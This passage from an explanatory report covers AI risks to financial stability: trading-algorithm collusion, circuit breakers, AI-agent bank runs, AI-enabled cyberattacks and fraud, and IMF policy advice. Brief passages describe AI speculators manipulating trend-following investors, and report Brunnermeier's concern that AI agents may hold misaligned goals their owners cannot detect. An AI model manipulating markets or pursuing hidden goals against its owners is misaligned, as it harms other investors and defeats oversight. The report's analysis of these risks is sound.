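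This collusion makes prices less informative and shares harder to trade, so other investors get worse deals, but it would not necessarily cause a crash. It is hard to prosecute because competition law usually requires an agreement, and the programs never make one.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer work by Dou and Goldstein that is closer to the IMF's concern. AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators might buy shares at 100, pushing the price to 105. Positive-feedback investors then buy and push it to 115. If the speculators sell at an average of 110, they profit, and the positive-feedback investors still hold the shares when the price returns to 100.

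The fall in this example begins because the speculators respond to other investors' habits. A wider variety of AI models would reduce herding but might not prevent this kind of fall, since speculators with different models could all learn that trend-followers are easy to exploit.

### Brunnermeier's argument

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton University, thinks people may be unable to understand or predict AI agents at all. He made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), presented in August at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting of central bankers in Wyoming. He urged bank regulators to address the risks early, according to *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (Crosman, 2026).

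Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that the brakes are bad, for example, but the buyer would understand if the seller explained. Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding" is more serious because an AI agent may base its decision on patterns that it can't translate into any concept people have. Even with a full record of its calculations, a person would not know why it sold.

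The asymmetry favours the agents, because they can learn from vast amounts of text and data how people think and respond. Brunnermeier also argues that the asymmetry hides misaligned goals, because people who cannot describe or check an agent's goal may not notice that it differs from what the owner wanted.

As a result, prices become harder to interpret. Central banks look at bond yields partly to learn what investors expect. If yields jump by 0.3 percentage points because investors fear inflation, a central bank may need to raise interest rates, but doing so could be a mistake if the jump happened because AI agents sold bonds for reasons nobody can explain.

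AI trading might also make it harder for central banks to keep investors guessing about when they will step in. Many are deliberately vague about this, a practice called constructive ambiguity. Suppose a central bank has never announced a rule but has bought bonds each time yields rose by half a percentage point in a week. An AI agent could find the pattern and buy just before the next rescue. Brunnermeier thinks only genuinely random decisions would remain unpredictable. But a central bank that decided by tossing a coin would leave a troubled market without help half the time.

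He also proposes blunter rules, stress tests that include AI-dominated markets, and separate markets that could keep working with people alone. Separation limits how far a shock can spread, but in normal times it makes it harder for a buyer in one market to take advantage of a low price in another.

Brunnermeier calls his proposals speculative and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. His central claim is that a counterparty cannot interpret an agent's decision rule even in principle, but he also says that explainability is a matter of degree and that current methods give partial answers. Partial answers may be enough for a regulator, which does not need to know why each agent sold if it can see that agents tend to sell together.

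Still, the ECB's experiment gives his concern some support. The language models caused fewer runs than the Q-learning programs, but they were harder to predict. A market full of such agents might be calm most of the time but become unstable with little warning.

### Would circuit breakers stop a crash?

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price movement. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Trading in an individual share also pauses for at least five minutes if its price moves very fast.

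Trading pauses can work well against fast programs. In the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover. In March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped US trading on four days, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

Circuit breakers can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before they were locked in, and the market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then suspended the rule. AI agents that could predict a halt might rush to sell even faster.

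On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and exchange-traded funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders could not tell what some funds were worth while the shares they held were not trading, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

Brunnermeier considers circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion". A kill switch turns off an AI system that misbehaves, and the Bank of England is researching how one might work for trading agents. Turning off one such system is straightforward, but turning off many at once could remove buyers as well as sellers. If AI systems place 60 of every 100 buy orders, switching them all off leaves only 40.

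A circuit breaker also helps only if someone uses the pause. After a false news report, 15 minutes is plenty of time to find the truth, so people and AI systems can return to trading with better information. But if the agents sold because they all have the same risk limit, they may start selling again as soon as trading resumes.

### Runs on cash

AI agents could also react together in ways that no stock exchange can pause. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October, a panel moderated by Vamvakidis discussed what would happen if many institutions' AI agents detected the same danger and hoarded cash, according to the Thai newspaper website bangkokbiznews (2026).

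Suppose ten banks each have to pay $10 billion today and expect to receive $10 billion from the others. If they pay steadily, the same money can circulate, and each bank needs only a little cash. But if every bank's system waits to be paid first, no payment goes through, even though every bank can afford what it owes.

The panel was about tokenization, which could let banks move money and assets at any hour. Naveen Mallela of the bank Standard Chartered said this would help a bank that holds Singapore dollars, for example, raise US dollars quickly during the day. That should make cash shortages less common. But bangkokbiznews reports a concern that money could drain away too fast for people to respond. If the market never closes, they also have no evening or weekend to work out a rescue.

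Barr is similarly concerned that AI agents might withdraw deposits faster than a bank can respond. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that experts consider a bank run by AI agents possible but unlikely any time soon, because of technical hurdles and because most depositors rarely move their money. Deposit insurance also helps, since an agent has no reason to withdraw money that the government guarantees. But Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly companies with deposits far above the insured limit, and companies are likely to be among the first to let AI agents manage their cash.

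### How much do AI agents trade now?

Algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets, according to research cited by the ECB. Much algorithmic trading consists of narrow tasks, such as splitting a pension fund's large order into small pieces or quoting prices all day, and people often still decide what to buy. The figure therefore does not mean that AI agents do most of the trading.

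There is no comparable figure for AI agents. The ECB expects them to expand AI's presence in finance soon, which suggests that their share is still small. Individual investors also increasingly ask language models for advice. If a million people ask the same chatbot whether to sell, their trades could be similar even though each person makes the final decision. But they would spread their orders over hours or days, and many would ignore the advice.

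Investigators might struggle to recognise a crash that AI agents caused. European rules require firms to report which algorithm made a trading decision, but two firms could report differently named algorithms that rely on the same AI model. Adrian warned that even sophisticated institutions can find it hard to explain why an AI-based strategy behaved as it did under stress. Regulators investigate large crashes closely, so the lack of a confirmed case is reassuring about those. It is much less reassuring about small crashes that reverse before anyone investigates.

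## How could AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud harm the financial system?

Cyberattacks endanger the financial system more by interrupting services than by stealing money. An attack could cause a run on cash even if every bank is solvent.

### From an outage to a crisis

Suppose attackers hit a bank with ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's data until the victim pays. Customers can't use their cards or see their balances, and when the service returns, some move their money elsewhere. If the bank has deposits of 100 and keeps 20 in cash and bonds it can sell quickly, it can cover withdrawals of 15. If customers want to withdraw 25, it has to sell loans at a loss or borrow from the central bank.

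If a cyberattack stops a bank from sending payments, other banks that rely on those payments could run short of cash before customers withdraw any money. The affected bank may still receive payments, so cash piles up there. If it normally sends and receives $10 billion a day, the other banks could be $10 billion short by the evening. In a 2020 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee estimated that an outage at any one of the five most active US banks would affect about 38% of the banking network on average.

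A central bank can lend cash to cover such a shortage, but it can't restore the records of who owns what if attackers destroy or alter them. Without accurate records, a healthy bank may be unable to prove that it is healthy.

An attack can also reach many firms through a supplier they share. According to the OECD, this is increasingly the main way cyber risk spreads in finance, and attackers get in through smaller suppliers. In 2017, hackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code disabled banks in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

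The OECD also warns that timing can make an attack worse. If AI shares have just fallen, a hedge fund may have to send its lender cash by the evening. An outage that stops the payment could look like a default, and the lender might sell the fund's shares into a falling market.

### Has a cyberattack ever caused a financial crisis?

No cyberattack is known to have caused a system-wide financial crisis. In its April 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, the IMF found that cyber incidents had "thus far not been systemic", although their number had almost doubled since before the pandemic. Most victims reported direct losses of around $500,000. The risk of losing $2.5 billion or more had grown, but $2.5 billion is only about 1% of what US banks earned in 2024.

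Several attacks have shown parts of the process on a small scale. In 2023, a ransomware attack on one cloud provider caused outages at 60 US credit unions, according to an IMF article republished by EACCNY. In July 2024, an attack on a technology supplier cut nearly 300 small Indian banks off from the country's payment systems for about a day. Those banks handled a tiny fraction of India's payments, so most people would not have noticed.

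In November 2023, ransomware hit a more central part of the financial system when it disabled the US brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for its clients. It temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlements, and ICBC had to send it money. The market for these bonds kept working, partly because ICBC could afford to help, but a brokerage without a rich parent might have failed.

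IMF staff found in 2024 that smaller US banks lost a modest share of their deposits after cyberattacks, but they found no major bank run.

Recorded attacks on financial firms have become more common. *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (Khiaonarong and Zheng, 2026) lists 1,246 cyber events at financial firms from 2014 to 2023, about 9% of the total across all industries. Finance's share rose from 6% to 13% over the decade. The database relies on web searches, so it misses incidents that firms kept secret, and some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

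This history is only moderately reassuring. Most of the attackers wanted money, and criminals seeking a ransom have little reason to destroy the banking system, but a hostile government might. All of these attacks also happened before AI models became good at hacking.

### How quickly do attackers exploit new flaws?

Much hacking exploits vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes that let an outsider do something the maker never intended. The maker fixes a vulnerability with a patch, which each user then has to install. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, in more than 70% of reported cases so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to produce a patch before attackers exploited the vulnerability. That was more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had nearly 300 days.

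Vamvakidis and Wu do not name the source of these figures or define "reported cases". The wording suggests that the figures cover publicly reported exploitation of flaws in all kinds of software. They therefore do not measure successful attacks on banks, or show that attackers exploit 70% of all flaws. In 2024, researchers published about 40,000 flaws. The security company VulnCheck found public evidence that attackers began exploiting 768 flaws that year, equal to about 2% of the number published.

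Data from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, show a much smaller rise than the IMF's. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers had used 97, or 70%, before a patch existed, compared with 62% in 2021 and 2022. However, Mandiant's data end in 2023 and may use a slightly different definition.

The comparison with 2021 could also be misleading if the database groups flaws by the year they became public. Suppose researchers disclose 100 flaws every January, and attackers exploit 35 immediately and the other 65 after 300 days. Flaws exploited immediately would make up 35% of all exploited flaws from 2021. By mid-October 2026, attackers would have exploited only the first 35 from that year, so the share would appear to be 100% even though attackers were no faster. This problem doesn't arise if the database groups flaws by the date of the attack.

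Attackers have almost certainly become faster, since Mandiant's other data show the same trend. For flaws that attackers exploited only after a patch was available, the average delay before exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. It is much less certain that the danger has doubled since 2021.

### What did the IMF say in May?

In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 7 May, the IMF explains that if AI finds a flaw in software or a payment network that many banks share, attackers can use it against all of them at once. The IMF calls the result "correlated failures" and warns that extreme losses could leave firms short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

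The faster attackers can exploit a flaw, the more firms they can reach. Suppose 1,000 financial firms use the same program and install a patch at a steady pace over the 20 days after its release. If attackers need 15 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw, 250 firms are still exposed. If AI lets them do it in two days, 900 are exposed. If attackers find the flaw before the program's maker does, all 1,000 firms are exposed.

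In a June IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about the scale on which AI could repeat old types of attack than about new ones.

In May, the IMF said two things still limited the danger: few people had access to the most capable AI models, and the specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly.

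### How well can frontier models hack?

The May analysis was partly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. According to the IMF, Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when used by non-experts. Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* reported that US officials called an emergency meeting with senior bank executives.

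The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. The jump in exploitation is serious for banks on its own, because publicly known flaws become more dangerous when attackers need less skill to exploit them.

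One of the protections the IMF listed weakened about a month after its analysis came out. On 9 June, Anthropic launched for general use a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Attackers can also run open models, which are less capable, without any company watching.

By autumn the effect was visible in real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported in November 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported that month. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was at least seven times as high. The Japanese figures cover all industries, and one attack on a supplier may lead many of its customers to file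 reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less.

The British agency's findings support Adrian and colleagues' view that scale matters more than novelty. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Large banks generally have good security, but their smaller suppliers may not.

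In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called the latest advances in AI an "OMG moment" (Hunt and Koopman, 2026, *Andrew Bailey*). At the end of that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that technology was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

### Can AI protect banks as well?

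AI helps defenders much as it helps attackers. Software makers can use it to search a program for flaws before release, and each flaw they fix protects every future user. The IMF thinks this could meaningfully reduce the risk from widely used financial software. Banks also have an advantage with their own programs because they can give an AI tool the full code, which outsiders normally can't see.

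OpenAI has likewise offered a restricted version of its GPT-5.5 model for cybersecurity. The IMF describes its approach as equipping defenders quickly and on a large scale, on the assumption that flaws and attacks will increase.

Defenders would have to become much faster to cancel out the attackers' gains. In the example with 1,000 firms, AI cut the time attackers needed from 15 days to two. If AI also cut the time it took all the firms to install the patch from 20 days to 10, 800 firms would still be exposed when the attack came. To get back to 250 exposed firms, all 1,000 would have to install the patch in less than three days.

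Installing patches in a hurry is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Banks test updates before installing them to prevent such failures, but until they finish, attackers can still exploit the flaws that the updates fix.

Some firms will also spend too little on defence because others would bear part of the damage. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million and other firms $30 million. The bank could prevent the attack by spending $2 million on defence. On average, this would save the bank only $1 million but save all the firms combined $4 million, so the bank has no financial reason to do it even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. Adrian and colleagues cite limited private incentives as a reason for governments to get involved.

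AI can also look for fraud in payments, but when fraud is rare, even an accurate system flags many honest payments. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and the system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest payments. It raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 50 flagged payments is fraudulent. If the bank blocks every flagged payment, it annoys thousands of customers.

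Banks could reduce these errors by sharing data. If a criminal's account receives one payment from a customer at each of ten banks, each bank sees a single ordinary transfer, but the ten together look suspicious. The IMF has called for this kind of cooperation, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Says AI Can Win Fraud Fight if Banks Start Sharing Data*.

Attackers probably have the advantage for now, because they need only one unpatched system, while thousands of firms have to install each fix. That could change if software makers use AI to remove most flaws before release, but banks would still be running a lot of older software.

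### Georgieva and Bailey on fraud

The Bangkok meetings included a separate event on fraud. On 14 October the IMF and the World Bank released the Bangkok Blueprint, a framework for dealing with fraud in digital finance. It is not formal policy guidance from either institution.

Georgieva said at the launch that fraud was now a systemic risk that directly affects economic stability, as well as a matter of consumer protection and law enforcement, according to bangkokbiznews' *เหตุฉ้อโกงชนวนวิกฤติระดับมหภาค ไทยชู “Bangkok Blueprint” สู่ความร่วมมือโลก* (2026). She said AI was increasing the scale of fraud. Digital finance depends on trust, and she warned that people who lose that trust may go back to keeping cash under the bed, according to posttoday's *ผู้นำองค์กรการเงินโลก ชู Bangkok Blueprint ผนึกกำลังสกัดภัยฉ้อโกงไซเบอร์* (2026).

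In *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud*, Koopman (2026) reports that Bailey similarly said a society can't function if people don't trust its money. Bailey complained that social media companies have no real liability for what appears on their platforms, and said finance could not solve the fraud problem alone.

In June, AI-generated advertisements on X showed Bailey fighting the British politician Nigel Farage and sent people who clicked on them to fraudulent websites. Koopman reports that the Bank of England found it "very hard" to trace the advertisements and get them taken down.

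### How does AI impersonation work?

A voice-cloning program analyses a recording of someone speaking and learns features such as pitch, accent and rhythm. It can then read any text in that voice. A short clip from social media may be enough to clone a voice. Video programs do something similar with faces, and some can replace a caller's face during a live call.

Criminals still have to persuade someone to act. They might call a parent in the child's voice, describe an emergency and ask for money at once. The victim sends it to an account the criminals control, and they quickly move it on. According to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026), Thailand's finance minister pointed out at the launch that the victim, the criminal and the money may be in three different countries.

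Companies can lose far more in one scam. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Criminals also use faked faces and voices to get past banks' identity checks, according to Banking Exchange's *AI-driven cyber threats raise fresh risks for financial stability, IMF warns*.

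Banks find it hard to stop scams in which the customer sends the money. A bank may notice a thief logging in from another country with a stolen password, but when the customer logs in as usual and approves the payment, the payment passes every security check. The World Bank's *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026) describes such authorised payments as a growing part of the problem.

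AI can increase fraud by making scams cheaper to run, even if they are no more convincing. Suppose a phone scam works on one person in 1,000 and brings in $1,500. If each call costs $2 in wages, 1,000 calls cost $2,000 and the scammer loses $500. If an AI system makes the calls for 10 cents each, they cost $100 and the scammer gains $1,400.

### How much money do people lose?

Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023, according to the FBI. In Asia and the Pacific, scam gangs took at least $88 billion in 2025, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, as quoted in AsiaOne's *IMF, World Bank launch 'Bangkok Blueprint' to fight cyber fraud* (2026).

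Global estimates are much less reliable. Georgieva put losses at $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion a year. The Thai finance minister used the higher figure and said it was 3% of world GDP, but $1 trillion is less than 1%.

According to AsiaOne, Bank of Thailand governor Vitai Ratanakorn said Asia accounted for 67% of global fraud losses in 2024. If the UN's $88 billion were 67% of the total, global losses would be about $131 billion, roughly a quarter of Georgieva's lower figure. The years and regions do not match exactly, and the UN figure is a minimum. Still, a gap this large suggests that the estimates measure different things or that some depend on large assumptions about unreported fraud.

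Khiaonarong and Zheng found that recorded cyber-enabled fraud had nearly tripled, and that the true amount was higher still because many victims don't report it and many countries publish no figures. None of the loss totals separates out fraud that involved AI, and victims who spoke to a cloned voice may never find out that it was fake.

### Is fraud a threat to financial stability?

For now, fraud mainly harms the people and businesses it targets. Covering all of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing in 2024 would have cost US banks about 6% of that year's profits, but most victims bore the loss themselves. Because the losses come steadily from many separate crimes, banks can plan for them in a way they can't for a sudden outage.

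Georgieva's warning depends on people losing trust in digital finance altogether. If they lost it gradually, banks would probably cope. Suppose a bank pays 1% interest on deposits of 100 and earns a profit of 1 a year. If customers withdraw 5 in cash and the bank replaces it by borrowing at 5%, its interest costs rise by 0.20 and its profit falls to 0.80. The bank may then lend less or charge more for loans, which is bad for the economy but isn't a crisis.

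Scam losses appear to be a larger share of GDP in developing economies than in richer ones, according to industry studies that Khiaonarong and Zheng cite. A World Bank official said in Bangkok that the share of adults in emerging markets with an account has risen from 40% to 75% in 15 years, bangkokbiznews reported. Many of these account holders are new customers with little savings, so one scam could drive them away from banking.

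A fake could threaten a bank much faster if it convinced customers that their deposits were unsafe. In May 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail led customers to queue at branches to empty their safe deposit boxes. The bank survived, but a convincing fake video of a bank's chief executive saying that the money was gone might do more damage, especially now that customers can move their deposits by phone in seconds.

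The World Bank was more cautious than Georgieva in its summary of the Blueprint, where it warned that fraud could "potentially undermine trust in the financial system". The evidence fits that wording better, since fraud has grown for years while people have kept moving their money online. Ordinary losses from scams probably would not threaten financial stability unless people started using digital accounts less.

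## What does the IMF want governments to do?

In their blog post, Vamvakidis and Wu set three priorities for governments: put public debt on a sustainable path, limit leverage and liquidity mismatches in AI, private credit and other nonbanks, and strengthen cyber defences. A fund has a liquidity mismatch if it may have to pay out cash sooner than it can sell its assets. They also advise emerging and developing economies to rebuild their financial reserves while borrowing is still fairly easy.

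The most specific proposal is extra capital requirements for banks that lend to AI companies, private credit funds and other nonbanks, along with limits on how much of this lending a bank can do. A year earlier, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) gave more general advice, calling for internationally agreed bank standards and closer oversight of nonbanks.

### Public debt

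A government's debt is sustainable if it doesn't keep growing faster than the economy. Debt stays the same relative to GDP when:

primary balance = debt × (r − g) ÷ (1 + g)

The primary balance is what the government collects minus what it spends, excluding interest payments. r is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the economy's growth rate, including inflation.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP and the economy grows by 5% a year. At an interest rate of 4%, the government can run a primary deficit of about 1% of GDP without increasing its debt ratio. At 6%, it needs a primary surplus of about 1%. It therefore has to raise taxes or cut spending by a total of about 2% of GDP, even though it has started no new programmes.

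Cutting spending too fast can shrink the economy enough to raise the debt ratio. If this government cuts spending by 1% of GDP and the economy shrinks by 0.5% as a result, tax revenue also falls, and the debt ratio drops by only about 0.3 points in the first year. If the economy shrinks by 1%, the ratio rises. Gradual cuts do less damage, but investors have to believe that later governments will carry them out.

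### What would a higher capital charge do?

The Bank of England's capital benchmark for major UK banks is about 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Risk weights make banks hold more capital against riskier loans.

Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data-centre company, and the loan has a risk weight of 100%. At a capital ratio of 13%, the bank funds the loan with $130 million of shareholders' money and $870 million from depositors and bondholders. Shareholders want a return of 12%, so the bank has to earn 16% on their money before paying tax at 25%. The rest of the funding costs 5%. On average, the money for the loan costs 6.43% a year.

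If regulators add five percentage points to the requirement, the bank needs $180 million of capital, and the average cost rises to 6.98%. The general rule is:

increase in loan rate = extra capital × (cost of capital − cost of other funding)

In this case, that is 5% × 11%, or 0.55 percentage points. The borrower pays an extra $5.5 million a year if the bank passes on the full cost. The increase could be smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank may accept a lower return.

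This would hardly slow data centre construction. If the company uses the loan for a $1.25 billion site that lasts five years and has to return 10% a year, the site must bring in about $330 million a year after running costs. The extra interest is less than 2% of that.

The charge would do more to protect the bank. A bank that has $130 million of capital behind the loan and loses $150 million when the borrower fails has to cover the other $20 million with capital that was supporting other loans. With $180 million, it can absorb the whole loss and have $30 million left.

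International bank rules already treat some of these loans as riskier. Under the Basel standards, a loan that finances a single project typically has a risk weight of 130% until the project is running. At a 13% capital requirement, a bank would need $169 million of capital for a $1 billion loan to an unfinished data centre.

But when a bank lends to a private credit fund whose investors take the first losses, the risk weight can be as low as 20%. The bank then needs only $26 million of capital for each $1 billion it lends. The economists Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein argue that this difference helps explain the growth of private credit. A higher capital charge on direct AI loans alone would give banks another reason to lend through funds, so it makes sense that Vamvakidis and Wu want to cover both kinds of lending.

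### Limits on concentration

The Basel standards generally limit a bank's lending to one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its main capital. They set no similar limit for a whole industry. A bank with capital of 100 could therefore lend 25 to each of ten AI companies, 250 in total. If a third of that lending defaulted and the bank recovered 40% of the defaulted amount, it would lose 50, half its capital. An industry limit of 100 would reduce the loss to 20.

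Regulators could also make more use of the existing limit. Banks have to consider whether one borrower's failure would bring down another, for example because one gets at least half of its revenue from the other. A neocloud that earns most of its money from one AI laboratory might count as part of the same group as the laboratory, in which case a bank could lend the two only 25 in total.

US regulators set a precedent in commercial property in December 2006, when they told banks to expect closer scrutiny if their construction loans exceeded 100% of their capital, or if their commercial property loans exceeded 300% and had grown quickly. Keith Friend, Harry Glenos and Joseph Nichols later found that 23% of the banks above both thresholds failed between 2008 and 2011, compared with 0.5% of those below both. This is good evidence that concentrated lending is dangerous, though the guidance came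 too late to prevent the concentration.

A limit on AI lending would be harder to define than a limit on property lending. The Fed's estimate of nearly $1 trillion in bank exposure includes electricity companies, some of which would have customers without AI. Leaving these companies out of the limit would miss part of that exposure, but including them could make it harder to finance power stations that the country needs even without AI.

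### Limits outside the banks

Regulators can limit hedge funds' leverage by setting a minimum safety margin on their loans. With a 2% margin, funds need $20 billion of their own money to hold $1 trillion of government bonds. With a 5% margin they need $50 billion, so they can absorb larger losses before they have to sell.

After Britain's bond crisis in 2022, the Bank of England recommended that funds that borrow against government bonds on behalf of pension schemes should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. A similar rule could require private credit funds to hold enough cash to cover some of the loans they have promised to make on demand.

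### Would the lending move elsewhere?

Some lending would almost certainly move to lenders that tighter rules don't cover. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied changes to British banks' capital requirements between 1998 and 2007. When regulators raised the requirements, the affected banks lent less, but British branches of foreign banks, which were not subject to them, lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

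US regulators had a similar problem after 2013, when they told banks to be more careful about lending to companies with heavy debts. Nonbanks took over much of the business and borrowed more from banks to pay for it, according to Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos. In December 2025 two of the regulators withdrew the guidance, partly because it had shifted lending to nonbanks, which they don't regulate.

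Moving lending out of banks is not always bad. A pension fund that lends its own money has no depositors who can suddenly demand it back, but the danger returns if the new lender borrows from banks. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, the October GFSR warns that US banks' exposures to nonbanks "could become a meaningful source of losses under severe stress". The British and American evidence therefore supports charging banks for loans to private credit funds, but it gives little reason to expect that bank rules can limit total AI debt.

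### Could tighter rules start a correction?

Higher capital requirements could cause instability if regulators raised them too quickly. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of AI loans and $6.5 billion of capital for them, exactly the required 13%. If the requirement rises to 18% and the bank can't raise more capital, it has to shrink those loans to about $36 billion. Neoclouds that need to refinance their debts could then run out of money, and investors might sell AI shares because they expect construction to slow.

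Regulators can reduce this danger by announcing the change a year or two ahead, or by applying it only to new loans. Under the second option, banks would hold no more capital against old loans than they do now. Regulators could also make the extra capital a buffer that banks may use in a downturn. Switzerland introduced such a buffer for mortgages in 2013 and removed it in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic.

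A buffer works only if banks build it before the losses arrive, which is a reason to start while AI companies can still borrow easily, even if the charge turns out to be unnecessary. In the example, the charge makes the loan about half a percentage point more expensive.

### Cyber rules that already exist

The IMF's advice on cybersecurity would change less, because Europe and the United States already have many of the rules it recommends. One of these is incident reporting, which requires a bank to tell its regulator about a serious attack or outage. Suppose hackers use a flaw at a shared supplier to attack one bank a day for ten days. If the first bank reports the attack within a day, the regulator can warn the supplier and the other nine banks, but if it waits a month, they will all have been attacked already.

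Resilience testing measures how well a firm copes with a cyberattack. In the most demanding tests, hired hackers try to break into a bank's live systems while only a few employees know about the test. The bank learns how quickly its staff notice the attack and how long they need to restore services.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it | Immediately, if the effects could be serious | Banks: within 36 hours of determining that an incident is serious |
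| Testing | Simulated attacks at least every three years at the most important firms | Simulated attacks at the largest firms, which must also restore key services within set limits | Examiners review banks' own tests; exchanges and clearing houses must test their defences at least every three years |
| Technology suppliers | Authorities oversee designated suppliers directly and can fine them | Regulators set rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates | Regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks |

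The EU rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, European authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers. It had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no AI laboratory. A supplier that doesn't cooperate can face fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day, for up to six months.

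These rules leave gaps. Tests usually examine one firm at a time, but the IMF is worried about failures at many firms at once. A bank may depend on companies it has never heard of, because its suppliers buy services from other suppliers. A report filed within 36 hours helps other banks only if the regulator passes on the warning quickly, since attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours.

### Reserves in emerging economies

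Usim (2026) reports in *$1.4trn AI financing exposure threatening global markets* that IMF officials at the press briefing in Bangkok advised emerging economies to let their exchange rates absorb pressure where appropriate. This lets central banks keep their dollars, but a weaker currency makes imported fuel and dollar debts more expensive. In April, IMF staff accepted that countries may sometimes need to sell reserves or manage the flow of money across their borders to prevent disorderly currency movements.

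Rebuilding reserves is expensive. A country that imports $2.5 billion of goods a month and has $3 billion in reserves needs another $4.5 billion to cover three months of imports. If it borrows that money at 8% and invests it in US Treasuries at 5%, the difference costs it $135 million a year. Buying dollars also weakens its own currency. Cheaper oil makes rebuilding reserves easier, and by 26 November the price had dropped to about $91 a barrel.

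Jason Wu also told reporters that regulators in Nigeria, where banks have recently raised new capital, should now stop new risks from building up. The IMF recommended adequate capital and cash requirements and prompt recognition of bad loans. A bank that keeps counting a bad loan at full value can pay dividends out of capital it has already lost.

### Why prevention?

The IMF says fiscal and monetary policy can do less to protect financial stability now than in much of the past two decades, because many countries have high debt and inflation. According to 耿 and 刘, the IMF therefore wants governments to focus on resilience, transparency and preparation.

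Higher interest rates would make emergency government spending more expensive to finance than it was in 2020. In the middle of that year, the US Treasury could borrow for ten years at less than 1%, so $3 trillion of emergency spending cost under $30 billion a year in interest. At 5%, the same borrowing would cost $150 billion a year, and investors who already doubt a government's finances might demand an even higher rate.

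If an AI slump brought inflation down, central banks could respond more forcefully than in 2020. In March 2020 the Bank of England could cut its main interest rate only from 0.75% to 0.1%. It raised the rate to 4% in November 2026, according to *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026), so it now has much further to cut. The increase also shows that inflation was still the more urgent problem.

To prevent a crisis that may never happen, governments also have to raise taxes, cut spending or accept more expensive credit. Better reporting of cyber incidents costs little by comparison, so the case for that part of the IMF's advice depends least on how likely a crisis is.

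### What had officials done by December 2026?

The IMF can attach conditions to its loans, but it can't impose them on a country that doesn't need to borrow. The United States, where most AI companies raise their money, can ignore the IMF's advice.

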